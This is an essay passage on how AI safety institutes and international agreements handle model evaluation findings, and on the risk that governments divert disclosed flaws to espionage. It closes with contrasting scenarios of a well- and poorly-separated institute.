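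Current diplomacy has not produced such a body. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission suggested that UN members consider one that could set standards and verify compliance. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. Without the United States and China, the body would have trouble getting access to most of the leading models.

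The Paris Call of 9 November is more cautious. Nine states and nine companies signed it, including Britain, France, Japan, Canada, Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include testing protocols and stress-test results. They also want to share timely information on serious incidents and explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

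The repository would make it easier to exchange findings that are already fairly safe to share. The declaration offers no equivalent for sensitive findings and does not say who decides which findings are sensitive. It also does not restrict what a government may do with an incident report. It promises confidential channels for whistleblowers, and an employee who discovered a diversion might try to use one, but the channels are for concerns about "systemic risks", which may not cover spying on a single company. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak. The US treasury secretary joined the discussions, but neither the United States nor China signed.

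Britain hopes to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to secure a global AI deal. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the prime minister presenting Britain as an honest broker. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four "guardrails" for a proposed Manchester Compact. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. UK AISI will publish details of new standards for discussion, and Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

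All four guardrails are about AI systems and the people who build or misuse them, and none limits what governments do with the information developers disclose. If the compact succeeded, agencies would have more incident reports that they could divert to offensive use. Britain could propose a fifth commitment, that governments will use these reports only for safety and defence. This would be awkward for Britain because its cyber defenders work inside GCHQ, but for the same reason other governments would notice if it accepted limits on itself.

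### Promises that outsiders can't check

Every arrangement so far depends at some point on a government keeping a promise in secret, and a government may break even a sincere promise in a crisis. When Americans answered the 1940 census, the law protected the confidentiality of their answers, but Congress suspended that protection in March 1942. The following year the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese descent in the Washington area. Historians did not publish the evidence until 2007.

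A law can at least make overriding a protection slower and more public. Congress had to vote to remove the census protection, whereas an intelligence director could cancel an informal understanding with a phone call. An institute could also promise to tell its partners if its legal protection changed. The partners couldn't recover what they had already sent, but they could stop sending more. They could also limit the damage beforehand by sharing only flaws that the developer already knew about.

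Inspection helps if it makes discovery likely enough to deter an offensive unit, which in the earlier example would hold back once the chance of discovery passed 10 percent. If an inspector examined one in five of the agency's operations at random, and always recognised a diverted finding, the chance would be 20 percent. Inspection deters the unit only if the unit bears the loss and the partner hears about the discovery. Britain's commissioner reports to the prime minister, who can remove sensitive passages before publication, so a foreign partner might never learn what an inspection found.

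A suspicious partner could run its own test by sharing a fake flaw. B's institute would tell only A about a weakness in a decoy system and watch whether anyone attacked it. An attack would be strong evidence of a leak or a diversion, though it wouldn't show which. If no attack came, B would learn little, because a careful agency might recognise the trap or have no interest in that target. If A discovered the trick, it would have reason to doubt B's real warnings.

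### The case against strict separation

Strict separation can be dangerous too. In August 2001 an FBI agent in New York wanted criminal investigators to join the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda. Headquarters refused, because officials misunderstood the rules that separated intelligence from criminal cases and so were more cautious than the law required. Two weeks later Mihdhar helped to hijack one of the airliners used in the September 11 attacks. Nobody can know whether the investigators would have found him in time. A tester who risked prison for telling the wrong colleague about a flaw might well hold back information that the law allowed them to share.

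AI may leave even less time to respond. In November 2026 Burnham said the speed and nature of a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested that AI tools had enabled it, although the investigation was continuing. A bill before Parliament would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If UK AISI needed a committee's approval before warning the cyber security centre about a new hacking technique, the warning could easily take longer than 24 hours.

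Institutes would also lose access to classified knowledge, since governments can't hire a second set of weapons scientists for every institute. But an institute can borrow experts and still control what information they take back to their own agencies. A weapons scientist can write the questions and grade the answers without learning which jailbreak produced them. The US nuclear security agency and Anthropic worked roughly this way in 2025, when the agency supplied a list of warning signs and the company used it to build a filter for dangerous conversations about nuclear technology. Hacking evaluations are harder to split this way, because a specialist who judges an attack usually has to see how it works.

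For urgent threats, the institute could immediately warn both defenders and the developer. It would withhold the working attack until the flaw was fixed, unless defenders needed it to protect someone, and would log any exception for an inspector to read. Defenders would get less detail and lose a little time, which seems reasonable when the flaw is in a friendly country's model. If criminals are already exploiting the flaw, speed matters more and there is little benefit in keeping it secret.

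### One flaw in two institutes

Suppose the institute in country A again finds instructions that make a model from country B reveal its users' confidential documents, and that the repair takes nine days.

In a well-separated institute, only the institute's own staff and a cleared chemist are working on the model that Monday, and the chemist sees only answers about chemistry. The testers log the flaw and tell the company and B's institute that afternoon. They also tell A's cyber defence agency, which is outside the intelligence services, that hospitals should stop giving the model patient records for now. On Wednesday A's signals intelligence agency hears about the warning and asks for the details and a few months' delay. The director replies that the law forbids sharing the details and that the company already knows. The inspector receives a copy of the request. Nine days after the discovery,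 the company releases its repair, compares its server records with the institute's log, and finds that the dates match. The agency may have found the flaw on its own in the meantime, but B's institute has no reason to blame A's institute for that.

In a poorly separated institute, a specialist from the signals intelligence agency watches the attack work on Monday. That evening the specialist describes it to colleagues who have been trying to read the mail of B's trade ministry. The agency's director, who decides when companies hear about flaws, puts this one before a review board, which agrees to keep it secret for 90 days. The hospitals receive no warning, because a warning might reach the company. On day 60 a criminal gang discovers the same instructions and starts selling patients' records. The company traces the theft, repairs the model by day 69, then searches its older records for the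 same instructions. It finds them in A's official test on the first Monday and, from that Thursday, in sessions that opened the trade ministry's files. It can't prove who ran those sessions. B's institute asks A's for an explanation, and the testers, who were never told what the specialist did, truthfully answer that they don't know.
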